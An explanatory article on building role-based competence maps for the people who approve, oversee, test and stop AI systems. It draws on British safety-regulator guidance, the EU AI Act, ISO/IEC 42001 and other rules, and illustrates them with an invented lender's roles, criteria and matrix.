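# Role-based competence mapping for AI safety in organisations that deploy AI

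## What a competence map is and what it is made of

A competence map records which people in an organisation may do which safety-related work with its AI systems, such as approving a system, running it, checking its output or stopping it. It also records what each person must know and be able to do, and what evidence shows that they can. Railways, chemical plants and makers of safety electronics used such records before anyone applied the idea to AI.

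ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields (ISACA, 2026). Some 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20 percent did not know who would be responsible if a system caused harm. In the full results, only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems (ISACA, 2026). Respondents who did not know an answer may have colleagues who do. But an organisation would probably call people like these respondents first in an incident, and a competence map would at least tell them whom to contact.

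Competence here means the ability to do a given activity to a stated standard in real working conditions. This is close to the definition used by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator in Great Britain. HSE refers to performing activities "to a recognised standard on a regular basis", so one good performance is not enough. It also wants organisations to consider emergencies and infrequent tasks as well as routine ones. Someone who supervises a chatbot well on ordinary days but has never had to switch it off has shown competence in only part of the job. A person can be competent without being an expert. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, from a British industry group for safety electronics, give the example of a worker who installs a pressure transmitter and must be able to do the installation, but need not be an expert in the theory of safe systems.

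### From a list of activities to a judgement about a person

HSE published *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) jointly with the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the British Computer Society. Its central argument is short and applies to AI almost unchanged.

The organisation first lists the activities that can affect safety, such as approving a model update or overriding an automated credit decision. It then groups related activities that one person could perform into a role. A role need not match a job title, and two people with the same title may hold different roles. The organisation uses the activities in each role to set competence criteria, which are testable statements of what a person must know or be able to do. An assessor then judges the evidence on whether each person meets the criteria. Finally, the organisation compares the results with the role's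 requirements, and a person whose results match them is competent for that role.

Starting a competence map from activities rather than job titles shows which activities have no role assigned to them. An organisation that starts from job titles will tend to write down what people with those titles usually know, and may never notice that nobody is responsible for stopping a faulty system at night.

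The final comparison can have an outcome between pass and fail. If the assessor finds a minor shortfall, HSE allows for the person to take on a very similar role with added precautions, such as closer supervision. HSE also says that the criteria, assessment and paperwork should be more rigorous when incompetence could do more harm.

The competence map is the whole arrangement of activities, roles, criteria, evidence and review dates. The matrix is the table that summarises it, with people or roles on one side and criteria on the other. People often use the two words interchangeably, which is unfortunate because someone can fill in the table without having done the work it summarises.

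### Why competence transfers poorly and fades

Competence in one technical job does not always carry over to the next. HSE uses connecting wires according to a diagram as an example of a skill that transfers between workplaces with little loss. At the other extreme, it describes a developer who is competent to write the software that manages a vehicle's engine. If asked to write software for a computer-controlled suspension, the same developer may not know how suspension systems fail or what hazards follow. Until they do, they are not fully competent for the new work, even though the programming looks much the same and the industry has not changed.

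The main thing that fails to transfer is knowledge of how a particular system goes wrong. The HSE guidance illustrates this with a sample assessment record concerning "John Smith" and software for emergency-shutdown systems in chemical plants. Smith presents a design he made for a car factory, and he does it well, identifying the design constraints and showing how the work followed company procedures. But the assessor records that he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems. With AI, it is easy to assume wrongly that being able to test a credit model for skewed results means an analyst also knows how users can get a conversational agent to make a promise its owner never authorised.

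Competence also depends on the organisation around the person. Wigham, Tham and colleagues (2022), in *It's the people, dammit! Assessing process safety competence*, argue that a manager who runs a plant competently at one company is not immediately competent to run a similar plant at another, because the hazards and colleagues differ. They add that competence changes over time even when the person stays in the same job.

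HSE describes that change over time in four stages. People who begin a new task are not competent and do not realise what they cannot do. Training makes them aware of their limits. With more training and experience they become competent, though they may still have to concentrate. Finally, the work becomes habit. The Office of Rail and Road's *Developing and maintaining staff competence* (2016), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, labels these stages unconscious incompetence, conscious incompetence, conscious competence and unconscious competence.

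After the last stage, a practised person may become incompetent again without noticing, either because the world has changed or because they have picked up bad habits in routine work. They are as confident and fluent as before, so asking them whether they are still competent will not reveal much. HSE therefore treats monitoring and reassessment as part of the system from the start.

The four stages are a teaching device that management trainers have used since the 1960s, and neither regulator offers measurements to support them. They do not predict how fast anyone's skill will fade. But the mechanism is plausible for AI, perhaps more so than for railways. A supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and staff who knew the old model's weaknesses will keep watching for those. The Office of Rail and Road also warns that people may become more likely to handle an event badly as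 they meet it less often. That warning would apply to emergency shutdowns of an AI system, which should be rare.

### Responsibility charts, training plans and AI literacy

Organisations often already have something that looks like a competence map, most commonly a chart of responsibilities, which sets out who must do a task, who answers for it, and whom to consult or inform. Such a chart assigns duties and authority but contains no evidence that the people named can carry them out. In the ISACA poll, 28 percent of respondents said the board or the executives would be responsible for harm from an AI system, which was the most frequent answer. That may well be right about accountability, but few directors could take a malfunctioning agent offline themselves. The reverse also happens, when a capable analyst spots the fault but has no permission to act. The European Commission's *Article 26*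 lists competence and authority separately, requiring the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

A training plan is the second candidate. It lists courses, dates and attendance, but doesn't show whether people became competent. HSE calls training important but "not sufficient on its own", because people consolidate knowledge and skill through practice. At sites with major accident hazards, its inspectors use the question set in HSE's *Competence assurance* to look for evidence of training and of assessment, with the "and" in capitals. *Competence assurance* also warns that operators of these sites may accept a generic vocational qualification as sufficient proof of competence, although it will always leave gaps specific to the site and process. People still confuse training with competence partly because attendance is easy to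 count. Wigham and colleagues note that a widely used set of safety indicators in the oil and gas industry includes the percentage of employees trained in hazard awareness, but competence assessment is not a reportable indicator.

AI literacy is the general skill, knowledge and understanding of AI that Article 4 of the EU AI Act calls on organisations to support among their staff. It is deliberately broad, and the law does not require any set level from each individual, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A member of staff may understand that language models invent facts and still miss an invented fact when busy. Literacy is a sensible foundation for everyone, but a competence map has to deal with named people and particular activities.

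### Where the practice comes from

The 2007 guidance took its form from an earlier HSE publication for the railways, which was also the basis for the rail regulator's current text. Railways had good reason to go first, because so much of their safety depends on drivers, signallers and track workers acting correctly when equipment fails.

Process plant operators reached the same conclusion through accidents. HSE names poor management of competence as a contributor to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia and BP's Texas City refinery. Wigham and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which the chief executive of a chemical company that had just merged with another wanted to know how he could be sure that the people running the newly acquired sites would manage their hazards properly. He had no way of knowing, so the company created an assessment in which each site leader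 had to explain to two senior assessors which major accidents could happen on the site and what would prevent them. Almost all of the site leaders turned out to be good.

The third root is functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with electronic and programmable systems on which people's safety depends. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. In 2007 HSE reported that the latest draft made staff competence mandatory, where it had previously been a recommendation. The second edition, of April 2010, kept the change. According to *A fresh approach to functional safety* (Curtis, 2011), the competence requirement had previously covered only the formal assessment of functional safety and now covered every activity. Voting on a third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a standards catalogue entry that lists among the changes more detailed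 requirements on people's competence and a clarification of how the standard's scope treats artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The method comes from industries such as rail and refining, so it may not fully suit a company whose AI systems cannot physically injure anyone. HSE counts an information system as safety-related if its errors can significantly affect safety. That would include some uses of AI, but hardly one that can only wrongly refuse a loan. Applying the method to such a system extends it, though HSE wrote the guidance to allow broader use. The more serious limitation is that the guidance supplies no criteria. Organisations must select them from elsewhere or write their own, and writing them for AI is a large part of the work because its failures are less familiar than those of a shutdown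 valve.

### An invented lender and one row of its matrix

A worked example makes the parts easier to see. Consider a lender with 600 staff that makes personal and small-business loans in the European Union. The lender is an invention, as are its employees and all its figures. It uses three kinds of AI system:

- A credit-scoring system, bought from a specialist vendor, scores each application and recommends approval or refusal. Twenty credit reviewers examine the cases that the system refers to them and may override its recommendation.
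- A customer-service agent, which runs on another company's general-purpose model, answers questions and can move a payment date.
- Coding assistants help 45 software staff to write and change code, including the code that feeds applicants' data to the scoring system.

The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, the category with its strictest duties. In the Act's terms, the vendor is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the lender is the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The reviewers who may override the scores are overseers, because the lender has assigned them to watch the system's outputs and correct them. Staff who simply use an AI system in their daily work, such as a service clerk working alongside the agent, are operators.

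One row of the lender's matrix concerns a reviewer, J. Marsh. It has eleven columns, so the table below turns it on its side.

| Column | Entry for J. Marsh | Purpose of the column |
|---|---|---|
| Person | J. Marsh | Names the individual whom the assessor judged |
| Role | Credit overseer | Gives the set of activities; Marsh's job title is senior underwriter |
| Activity | Override the scoring system's recommendation on a referred application | States the piece of work that can cause or prevent harm |
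| Criterion | In 40 past applications, 8 of them with a wrong recommendation, finds at least 7 of the 8, overrides no more than 2 sound recommendations, and supports each override from the file | Sets the standard in a form that a person can pass or fail |
| Context | Personal loans up to €30,000; version 4 of the scoring model; normal working pace | Marks the conditions to which the judgement applies |
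| Evidence | Test on 14 September 2026: found 7 of 8 errors, overrode 1 of 32 sound recommendations, supported all 8 overrides | Shows what the assessor relied on |
| Result | Meets the criterion | Records the comparison of evidence with criterion |
| Assessor | P. Iyer, head of credit quality | Identifies who made the judgement and can explain it |
| Restriction | A second overseer countersigns overrides on loans above €15,000 | Limits what Marsh may do alone |
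| Action plan | Fifteen supervised reviews of loans above €15,000 by 31 January 2027 | Says how Marsh can remove the restriction |
| Valid until | 14 September 2027, or the release of version 5 if that comes first | Sets the date or event that triggers reassessment |

Most of these columns follow what HSE recommends for an assessment record, including the context, the restrictions and the period of validity. The Office of Rail and Road sets a lower minimum for a person's competency record: the activity, the standard achieved, the assessor's name and the expiry date. A small firm could begin with those four and add the others where the risk justifies it.

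The criterion has two numerical limits because a reviewer judged only on errors found could pass by overriding everything. The limit on overriding sound recommendations prevents this, and requiring support from the file makes a lucky guess less likely to count. The lender sets both limits and should be able to defend them.

The restriction is there because only three of the 40 test cases involved loans above €15,000, too few for Iyer to judge how Marsh handles them. Under this row, Marsh can work alone on loans up to that amount, where the test was informative, but needs a countersignature on larger ones. This avoids both failing her and ignoring the gap in the evidence.

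For the management board, the lender condenses its rows into the usual grid, with people down the side, criteria along the top and a tick where someone has passed. Marsh's row becomes one tick. Her team leader works from the full row, because the tick doesn't show that Marsh needs a second signature to override a decision on a €25,000 loan.

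## The competence duties that law and standards impose

None of the main AI laws and standards requires a competence map by name, but several require parts of one. Some duties only require an organisation to take measures, such as running a course, whatever its staff learn from it, and a training record may be enough to show that it has done so. Others require particular people to have certain abilities, so the organisation needs criteria and evidence for each person.

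### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The EU is the first jurisdiction to place a binding AI literacy duty on organisations across the whole economy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. The duty, in Article 4 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers and deployers, including those whose systems pose little risk. The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to make their best effort to bring their staff, and others who operated AI systems for them, up to "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but the Act never specified what level was sufficient.

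*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under a new sentence they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

Much of Article 4 stayed the same, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The duty still covers contractors who operate AI systems on the organisation's behalf. Employers must still consider what staff and contractors already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. For a lender, those people include loan applicants, so a course on writing better prompts would leave out part of what the lender must consider.

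The recitals to the European Union's amending regulation justify the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. I think a stronger argument is that employers had no good way to prove a sufficient level of AI literacy.

Interface cites a 2024 systematic review, which found that the validated AI literacy tests were for students and the general population, and that researchers had checked few of them beyond basic validity. An employer could hardly have used them to show that its credit reviewers knew enough.

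The change weakens employers' reason to check whether their training worked. An employer that knew its staff had learned nothing from a course would have struggled to claim its best effort under the old text, but under the new one it could argue that the course was still a supporting measure. However, the old duty already required effort rather than results, so the change is smaller than it appears from the two key phrases.

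National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules in each member state, supervise and enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines. The consequences of ignoring Article 4 may therefore vary between countries.

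### The German regulator's reading

*AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that organisations do not need certificates, a standardised course or an AI officer to comply with Article 4, and that authorities need not check organisations' measures in advance. Lewis Silkin similarly says that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify each person's competence.

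The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording each measure's type, content, duration and participants. It also advises organisations to evaluate their measures regularly and offer refresher training when systems or uses change. Organisations may choose their own measures, but their choices should be plausible and understandable to others.

The guidance also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results. The regulator does not say which law would govern such a claim, so it is unclear how widely the warning applies. Training records would show that an employer took measures under Article 4, but they would probably help less after an accident, when the dispute may be about whether the worker involved was prepared for the task.

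### Article 26(2) and the people who oversee high-risk systems

Deployers of high-risk systems face a stricter duty. Article 26(2) requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Because the article lists competence separately from training, completing a course cannot be enough on its own.

Authority is also a separate condition, so a skilled reviewer who cannot change a wrong refusal does not meet the requirement. This does not rule out limits like the countersignature J. Marsh needs on larger loans, but the lender would have to make sure a second overseer with the power to sign is available when she needs one.

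The Act does not define competence, and Article 26(2) does not prescribe any form of record. Article 14(4) comes closest to setting criteria, listing abilities such as interpreting the system's output and stopping it. The European Union's amending regulation provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 26, and these may settle some of the uncertainty. An authority might accept training records as sufficient proof of competence in straightforward cases, but relying on them alone is risky because the Act's wording requires more.

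Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for breaching most operator obligations, including the deployer duties in Article 26, as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. ("Operator" is the Act's term for providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, not for staff who use a system.) The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, while the lower now applies to small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies above the small and medium-sized category with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. If the invented lender, with its 600 staff, had a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would be €3 million.

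### The deferred dates

Article 26(2) does not apply yet. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** applies to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** applies to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

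Systems already in use get further relief, which could matter more to the lender than either date. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Orrick describes the trigger as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing a scoring model with one of a different type might well qualify, but a routine correction probably would not.

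This relief is a weak basis for planning because the vendor decides when to redesign the system. A redesign could bring the lender under Article 26(2) before anyone has assessed its twenty reviewers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Two voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. Nobody has to adopt it, though a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. Clause 7.2 deals with competence and contains four requirements:

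1. The organisation determines what competence people need if they work under its control and their work affects its AI performance.
2. It ensures that these people are competent on the basis of appropriate education, training or experience.
3. Where applicable, it acts to acquire competence that is missing, and evaluates whether the action was effective.
4. It keeps appropriate documented information as evidence of competence.

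This duty depends on ability and covers far more people than Article 26(2). Unlike Article 4, it also requires a check on results. Its weakness is the phrase about education, training or experience, which lets an auditor accept a degree and ten years' service as proof of competence. HSE's method would require evidence that the person can do the particular activity. In August 2026, Interface was still treating the 2023 edition as the model for recording competence.

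The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary. Two of its items concern competence. Under GOVERN 2.2, an organisation's personnel and partners receive training in AI risk management so that they can carry out their duties in line with its policies and agreements. Under MAP 3.4, the organisation defines, assesses and documents processes for operator and practitioner proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness.

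Interface, citing the framework's 2023 text, summarises it as calling only for risk training relevant to people's duties. This is a fair summary of GOVERN 2.2 but omits MAP 3.4, which goes beyond training. However, MAP 3.4 refers to processes for proficiency, so an organisation could meet its wording by assessing those processes without testing any individual operator. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the framework to be revised, but the changes it listed concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change, not training.

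### Rules for governments' own AI

The Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), binds US federal agencies. Its training rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum lists access to credit among its examples, so a federal agency using a system like the lender's could well fall under the rule.

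Agencies must ensure sufficient and periodic training, assessment and oversight, so that operators can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. The memorandum leaves the form of the assessment and the pass mark to each agency. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they had put this and the other minimum practices in place. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Limited pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after giving written reasons.

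Agencies were still applying the memorandum in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised them on how to use it in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded AI used to evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still strongly influence who gets a job.

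OPM's reading depends on an official who can examine the AI's work independently. But once the use falls outside the high-impact category, the memorandum no longer requires the agency to train or assess that official for the task. An agency would still have good reason to do so voluntarily, since its case for the exemption rests on the quality of the review.

Canada ties training to the stakes of the decision. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal institutions must train employees well enough to review, explain and oversee an automated decision system. A scored questionnaire determines the system's impact level, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, and the level determines the requirements. In the 2023 text of the directive, the training requirements are:

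| Impact level | Likely effect of the decision | Training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| III | High; can be difficult to reverse | Documentation, plus completed training courses |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses, and a means to verify completion |

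The stated aim of the training is to give people an ability, but even at Level IV the institution has to verify only that they completed it. An employee could attend every course and meet the table's training requirement while still being unable to explain a decision. The directive remains in force. It was amended on 24 June 2025 after its fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so institutions should take their training requirements from the amended version.

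### What applies to the lender

The American and Canadian rules bind government bodies, so the invented lender can borrow ideas from them but doesn't have to follow them. Its competence duties under the AI Act differ considerably across its three systems.

For the credit-scoring system, Article 4 already requires measures to support the AI literacy of the twenty reviewers. From 2 December 2027, or from a later redesign, Article 26(2) will add a duty that depends on what each reviewer can do. Marsh's row already suits that duty because it records a tested ability and the limits of her authority. If version 5 of the scoring model significantly changes the design and is released after 2 December 2027, its release would end her current assessment and bring Article 26(2) into effect for the system.

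The **customer-service agent** is not high-risk in its present use, so only Article 4 of the two duties applies. That would change if the lender let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness. The lender may be the agent's provider as well as its deployer, depending on who developed it and under whose name it runs, but the literacy duty is the same for both roles. Any commitments the underlying model's developer has under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models do not pass to the lender. Even in its present use, the agent could move hundreds of payments to the wrong date overnight. Neither article would require the lender to have someone on duty who can stop it, so the lender has to decide for itself to include that activity in its competence map.

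Article 4 also covers the 45 software staff who use coding assistants. They do not oversee the scoring system, so Article 26(2) does not apply to them, even though a mistake in their code could corrupt the data behind every score. If the lender adopted ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.2 would cover them because their work affects the performance of its AI. It would also cover the staff who run the customer-service agent. This voluntary standard would impose a stronger competence duty on both groups than the AI Act does.

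| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status | What it demands | Record expected | How an organisation meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Applies since 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 | Measures to support AI literacy | None prescribed; the German regulator advises recording content, duration and participants | By taking measures |
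| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I); relief for systems already in use | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | None prescribed | Only if the overseers are able and authorised |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.2 | Organisations that adopt it | Current edition from 2023; voluntary | Competent people wherever their work affects AI performance | Documented evidence of competence | Only if the people are competent |
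| NIST framework, GOVERN 2.2 | Nobody; voluntary | 2023 text | Training in AI risk management | None prescribed | By taking measures |
| NIST framework, MAP 3.4 | Nobody; voluntary | 2023 text | Processes for operator and practitioner proficiency | Documented processes | By taking measures, though they should concern ability |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Issued April 2025; in use in August 2026 | Periodic training, assessment and oversight of operators | Documented implementation, due by 3 April 2026 | By measures that include assessing operators |
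| Canada's directive | Federal institutions using automated decision systems | In force; amended June 2025 | Training that rises with impact level (2023 text) | Verification of completed training at Level IV | Mostly by taking measures |

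## Turning safety-related activities into roles and criteria

Article 26(2) will require the invented lender to have competent people overseeing its credit-scoring system. It doesn't settle who else needs to be competent, or at what. The lender has to work that out from its own systems, in six steps that build on HSE's method of starting from activities:

1. List the AI systems.
2. List how each one could cause harm.
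3. List the human activities that prevent or limit that harm.
4. Group the activities into roles.
5. Separate activities that one person must not hold together.
6. Write criteria for each activity.

Ready-made tiers and published role catalogues can save some of this work, but they don't cover the harms specific to one organisation. It therefore helps to understand the full procedure first.

### From systems to activities

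The list of systems should include AI that nobody formally bought, such as a chatbot that staff open in a browser or a scoring feature added by a software update. It should also list each system's uses separately. A mistake does more immediate damage when the lender's customer-service agent moves a payment date than when it answers a question.

For each use, the organisation asks what happens if the output is wrong, if someone misreads or ignores a correct output, if the system stops, and if its behaviour changes. Staff who handle complaints often know more about this than the people who chose the system. The answers need to be specific enough to test, such as "refuses applicants with irregular incomes who repay as reliably as others" rather than "bias".

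The third step is to ask who could prevent, notice or limit each harm. This includes the people who set automatic safeguards and respond to them. For example, if the lender caps the agent at 50 payment changes an hour, the cap would slow down a malfunctioning agent, but someone has to choose the limit and someone has to respond when the agent reaches it.

Without a filter, the list of activities soon covers half the company. A useful filter is to ask what harm would become more likely or more serious if someone did the activity badly. If there is no such harm, the activity stays off the competence map. The lender ends up with twelve activities, which it groups into seven roles.

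| Role | Activity | Harm that the activity prevents or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Accept or refuse the remaining risk of a new system or use | A system goes live although its likely harm outweighs its benefit |
| AI safety officer | Check the vendor's evidence for a new version of the scoring model | The new version works badly for the lender's applicants |
| AI safety officer | Approve or reject the release of a change | A faulty change reaches customers |
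| AI safety officer | Suspend the scoring system and send all applications to manual review | Wrong scores continue after someone has noticed them |
| Compliance officer | Check samples of work and records from the other roles | Safeguards exist only on paper |
| Change builder | Build a change to the data feed, the score cut-off or the agent's instructions | The scoring system receives wrong income figures, or the agent gains a permission it should not have |
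| Change builder | Check code from a coding assistant before submitting it | A fault enters the software unnoticed |
| Evaluator | Test a change on past cases before release | A change treats some groups of applicants worse |
| Evaluator | Watch live results and report unusual movements | The system drifts away from its tested behaviour |
| Credit overseer | Override the recommendation on a referred application | An applicant who could repay is refused, or one who could not is approved |
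| Agent operator | Correct the agent's errors and take over the conversation | A payment moves to the wrong date, or the agent promises an unauthorised concession |
| Agent operator | Stop the agent at any hour | One error spreads to hundreds of accounts |

Activities belong in the same role when they require the same knowledge and the same view of the system. An operator who corrects wrong payment dates is well placed to notice when the error keeps recurring, so correcting the agent and stopping it form one role. When the lender added "at any hour" to that role, it also saw that its service department needed a night rota.

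The credit overseers do not get the power to suspend the scoring system. J. Marsh and her colleagues see only the applications that the system refers to them, so they are poorly placed to judge whether it is failing on the rest. They can report a pattern to a safety officer, who can compare it with the evaluators' figures.

Eighty-six people hold the seven roles: one executive, two safety officers, one compliance officer, 45 software staff, three evaluators, 20 credit reviewers and 14 service staff. The other 514 employees need some general AI literacy but do not need a row in the matrix.

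### Activities that one person must not hold together

The lender's first draft included a "scoring lead" role, whose holder would build changes to the data feed and also approve their release. Combining these duties looked efficient because the engineer who maintains the feed understands it best and could release an urgent correction within the hour.

The lender rejected it because builders who review their own work do not catch their own mistaken assumptions. For example, the engineer might change the feed so that it passes on missing income figures as zero instead of marking them as unknown. If she wrongly believes that the scoring system ignores zeros, she will not think to test for them. She will approve the change in good faith, and the system will start refusing applicants who left their income blank.

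SFIA, which publishes an international framework of digital skills, distinguishes four patterns of responsibility in AI work. Engineers build and run systems, governance staff set the requirements and judge the risk, and change staff help people adopt the systems. Auditors check the whole arrangement and are not responsible for designing or repairing the controls. SFIA says that separation between these roles is "not optional", because it prevents people from giving assurance about their own work.

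The same reasoning rules out several other combinations at the lender:

- An evaluator does not test a change that he or she helped to build.
- The compliance officer does not approve releases, since she later checks whether the approvals were sound.
- Nobody assesses their own competence, which is why P. Iyer judged Marsh's test.

The lender assigns the approval of changes to safety officers outside the software department. Letting engineers approve each other's changes would also comply with the rule as written, and would be much better than self-approval, but two engineers with the same manager and deadline may be reluctant to delay each other's work.

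Because the safety officers are separate from the builder, they know less about the code, and an approver who cannot follow the evidence will simply sign. Under SFIA, governance staff should be able to interpret logs, model documentation and evidence from the data pipeline, even though they are not responsible for the engineering. The lender also needs two safety officers, so that the decision does not fall back to the builder when one is on holiday.

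### Contractors, suppliers and small firms

A contractor who performs one of the twelve activities needs a row in the matrix like anyone else, even if they have done similar work for other lenders for years. The row and the contractor's access should end when the contract does.

Suppliers are harder to include in the competence map. The vendor's engineers, who retrain the scoring model, probably affect its safety more than most of the lender's staff do, but the lender cannot assess them individually. It can record retraining as the vendor's activity and add its own activity of checking the vendor's evidence. Because the vendor is testing its own product, the lender's evaluators repeat some of the tests on data from the lender's past applicants. The contract should also guarantee notice of new versions, because Marsh's assessment expires when version 5 arrives, and the other nineteen reviewers'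 assessments may expire too.

Small firms cannot give every role to a different person. The February draft of *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (2026), a catalogue from the European standards body CEN, acknowledges that one person in a small organisation may plan, develop, deploy, run and oversee an AI system on top of other duties. However, its discussion of company size does not name any roles that should stay separate, which fits poorly with SFIA's firm position on separating roles.

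The two positions are compatible if a small firm has different people make and check each decision, without permanently dividing the roles between them. Suppose a credit broker has nine staff, and one of them sets up the chatbot, edits its instructions and answers complaints about it. A colleague could approve each edit, and the two could swap roles for the next. If no colleague could judge the edits, the broker could pay an outsider to review them or keep the supplier's standard settings, which is often the safest option for a firm with nobody to check its work. The competence map should still list the roles separately, with the same name against several of them, to show which roles each person combines.

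### Writing a criterion that someone can fail

A typical first attempt at a criterion is "Understands AI risk", which is so vague that two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same person without either being wrong. "Can explain the main risks of the scoring system" is better because an assessor can test it by asking, but a fluent explanation does not show that the person would spot a dangerous change in a forty-page release file.

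The way out is to tie the phrase to an activity and ask what good and bad performance look like. Take the safety officer's approval of releases. As in Marsh's test, the criterion needs a limit on both missed faults and needless rejections, which would tempt the builders to find a way round her. An assessor can observe her decision and her written reasons. The conditions matter as well, because reviewing a file with the builder at her elbow is easier than reviewing it alone. Put together, these points give a criterion such as this one, with invented numbers:

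> The officer receives six release files for changes to the scoring data feed, three of which contain a fault that should block release. She rejects all three, names the fault in each, and rejects no more than one of the sound changes. She works from the usual file, has one working day and does not consult the builder.

For an agent operator, "understands AI risk" becomes a different test. After an alarm outside office hours, the operator must use their own access to stop the agent within ten minutes, then confirm from the account log that payment dates are no longer changing. A safety officer could easily pass the first test and fail this one, and the vague phrase would have hidden that difference.

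Some activities cannot be assessed by counting. The accountable executive might accept the risk of a new system twice a year, and nobody can prepare a set of past cases with known right answers to test her on. Her criterion can instead list what her reasons must include: the harm she is accepting, who would suffer it, the evidence she relied on, and the event that would make her withdraw approval. An assessor can check whether each part is there and whether it matches the facts in the file.

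When criteria must be testable, organisations may keep the ones that are easy to test and drop the rest. For example, willingness to stop a profitable system on incomplete evidence matters a great deal but is hard to simulate in an assessment. Such a criterion should stay in the map even if the evidence that someone meets it will be weak.

### Starting from tiers

Working from hazards takes time, and most employees will never hold a safety-related role. For them, a quicker starting point is to sort staff by how they deal with AI. Interface proposed three tiers for this purpose in August 2026:

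- **L0** covers everyone within the organisation's remit, including contractors and service providers. They should know what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. A record of awareness training is sufficient.
- **L1** covers people whose role requires them to use AI. They should know how their particular systems fail, how to verify outputs and when to escalate a problem. The organisation keeps training records for each system and a written rationale that links the training to roles and risks.
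- **L2** covers people assigned to operate or oversee high-risk systems. They should be able to recognise malfunction and drift, detect bias, and know when and how to intervene. The organisation documents an assessment of their competence, and reviews it at least once a year or when the system changes.

The tiers are cumulative, and a person's tier does not depend on seniority or technical background. Someone who uses a chatbot occasionally is at L0 and moves to L1 once it becomes integral to their job. Interface also places the procurement of high-risk tools at L2, which is sensible because a poor purchase limits what any overseer can do later.

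An organisation with hundreds of users could sort them this way in a few days. But the tiers place some staff too low for the harms on the lender's list. Marsh and the other reviewers are correctly in L2. The service staff who can stop the agent at night fall into L1 because the agent is not legally a high-risk system, so they would need only a training record and a rationale. Most of the 45 software staff are also in L1, although an error in their code could distort every credit score.

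Interface describes the tiers as based on the consequences of a person's work with AI, but the boundary between L1 and L2 depends on the system's legal category. That is reasonable for a framework that implements Article 4. The tiers therefore suit general literacy, but they are a poor substitute for the hazard list where a system outside the high-risk category can still do serious damage.

### Starting from a published catalogue

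A catalogue of roles is most useful when an organisation needs to recruit, write job descriptions or compare its posts with those of other employers. An organisation that has made its own list can also check it against the catalogue, because the people who wrote the list could only include harms they thought of.

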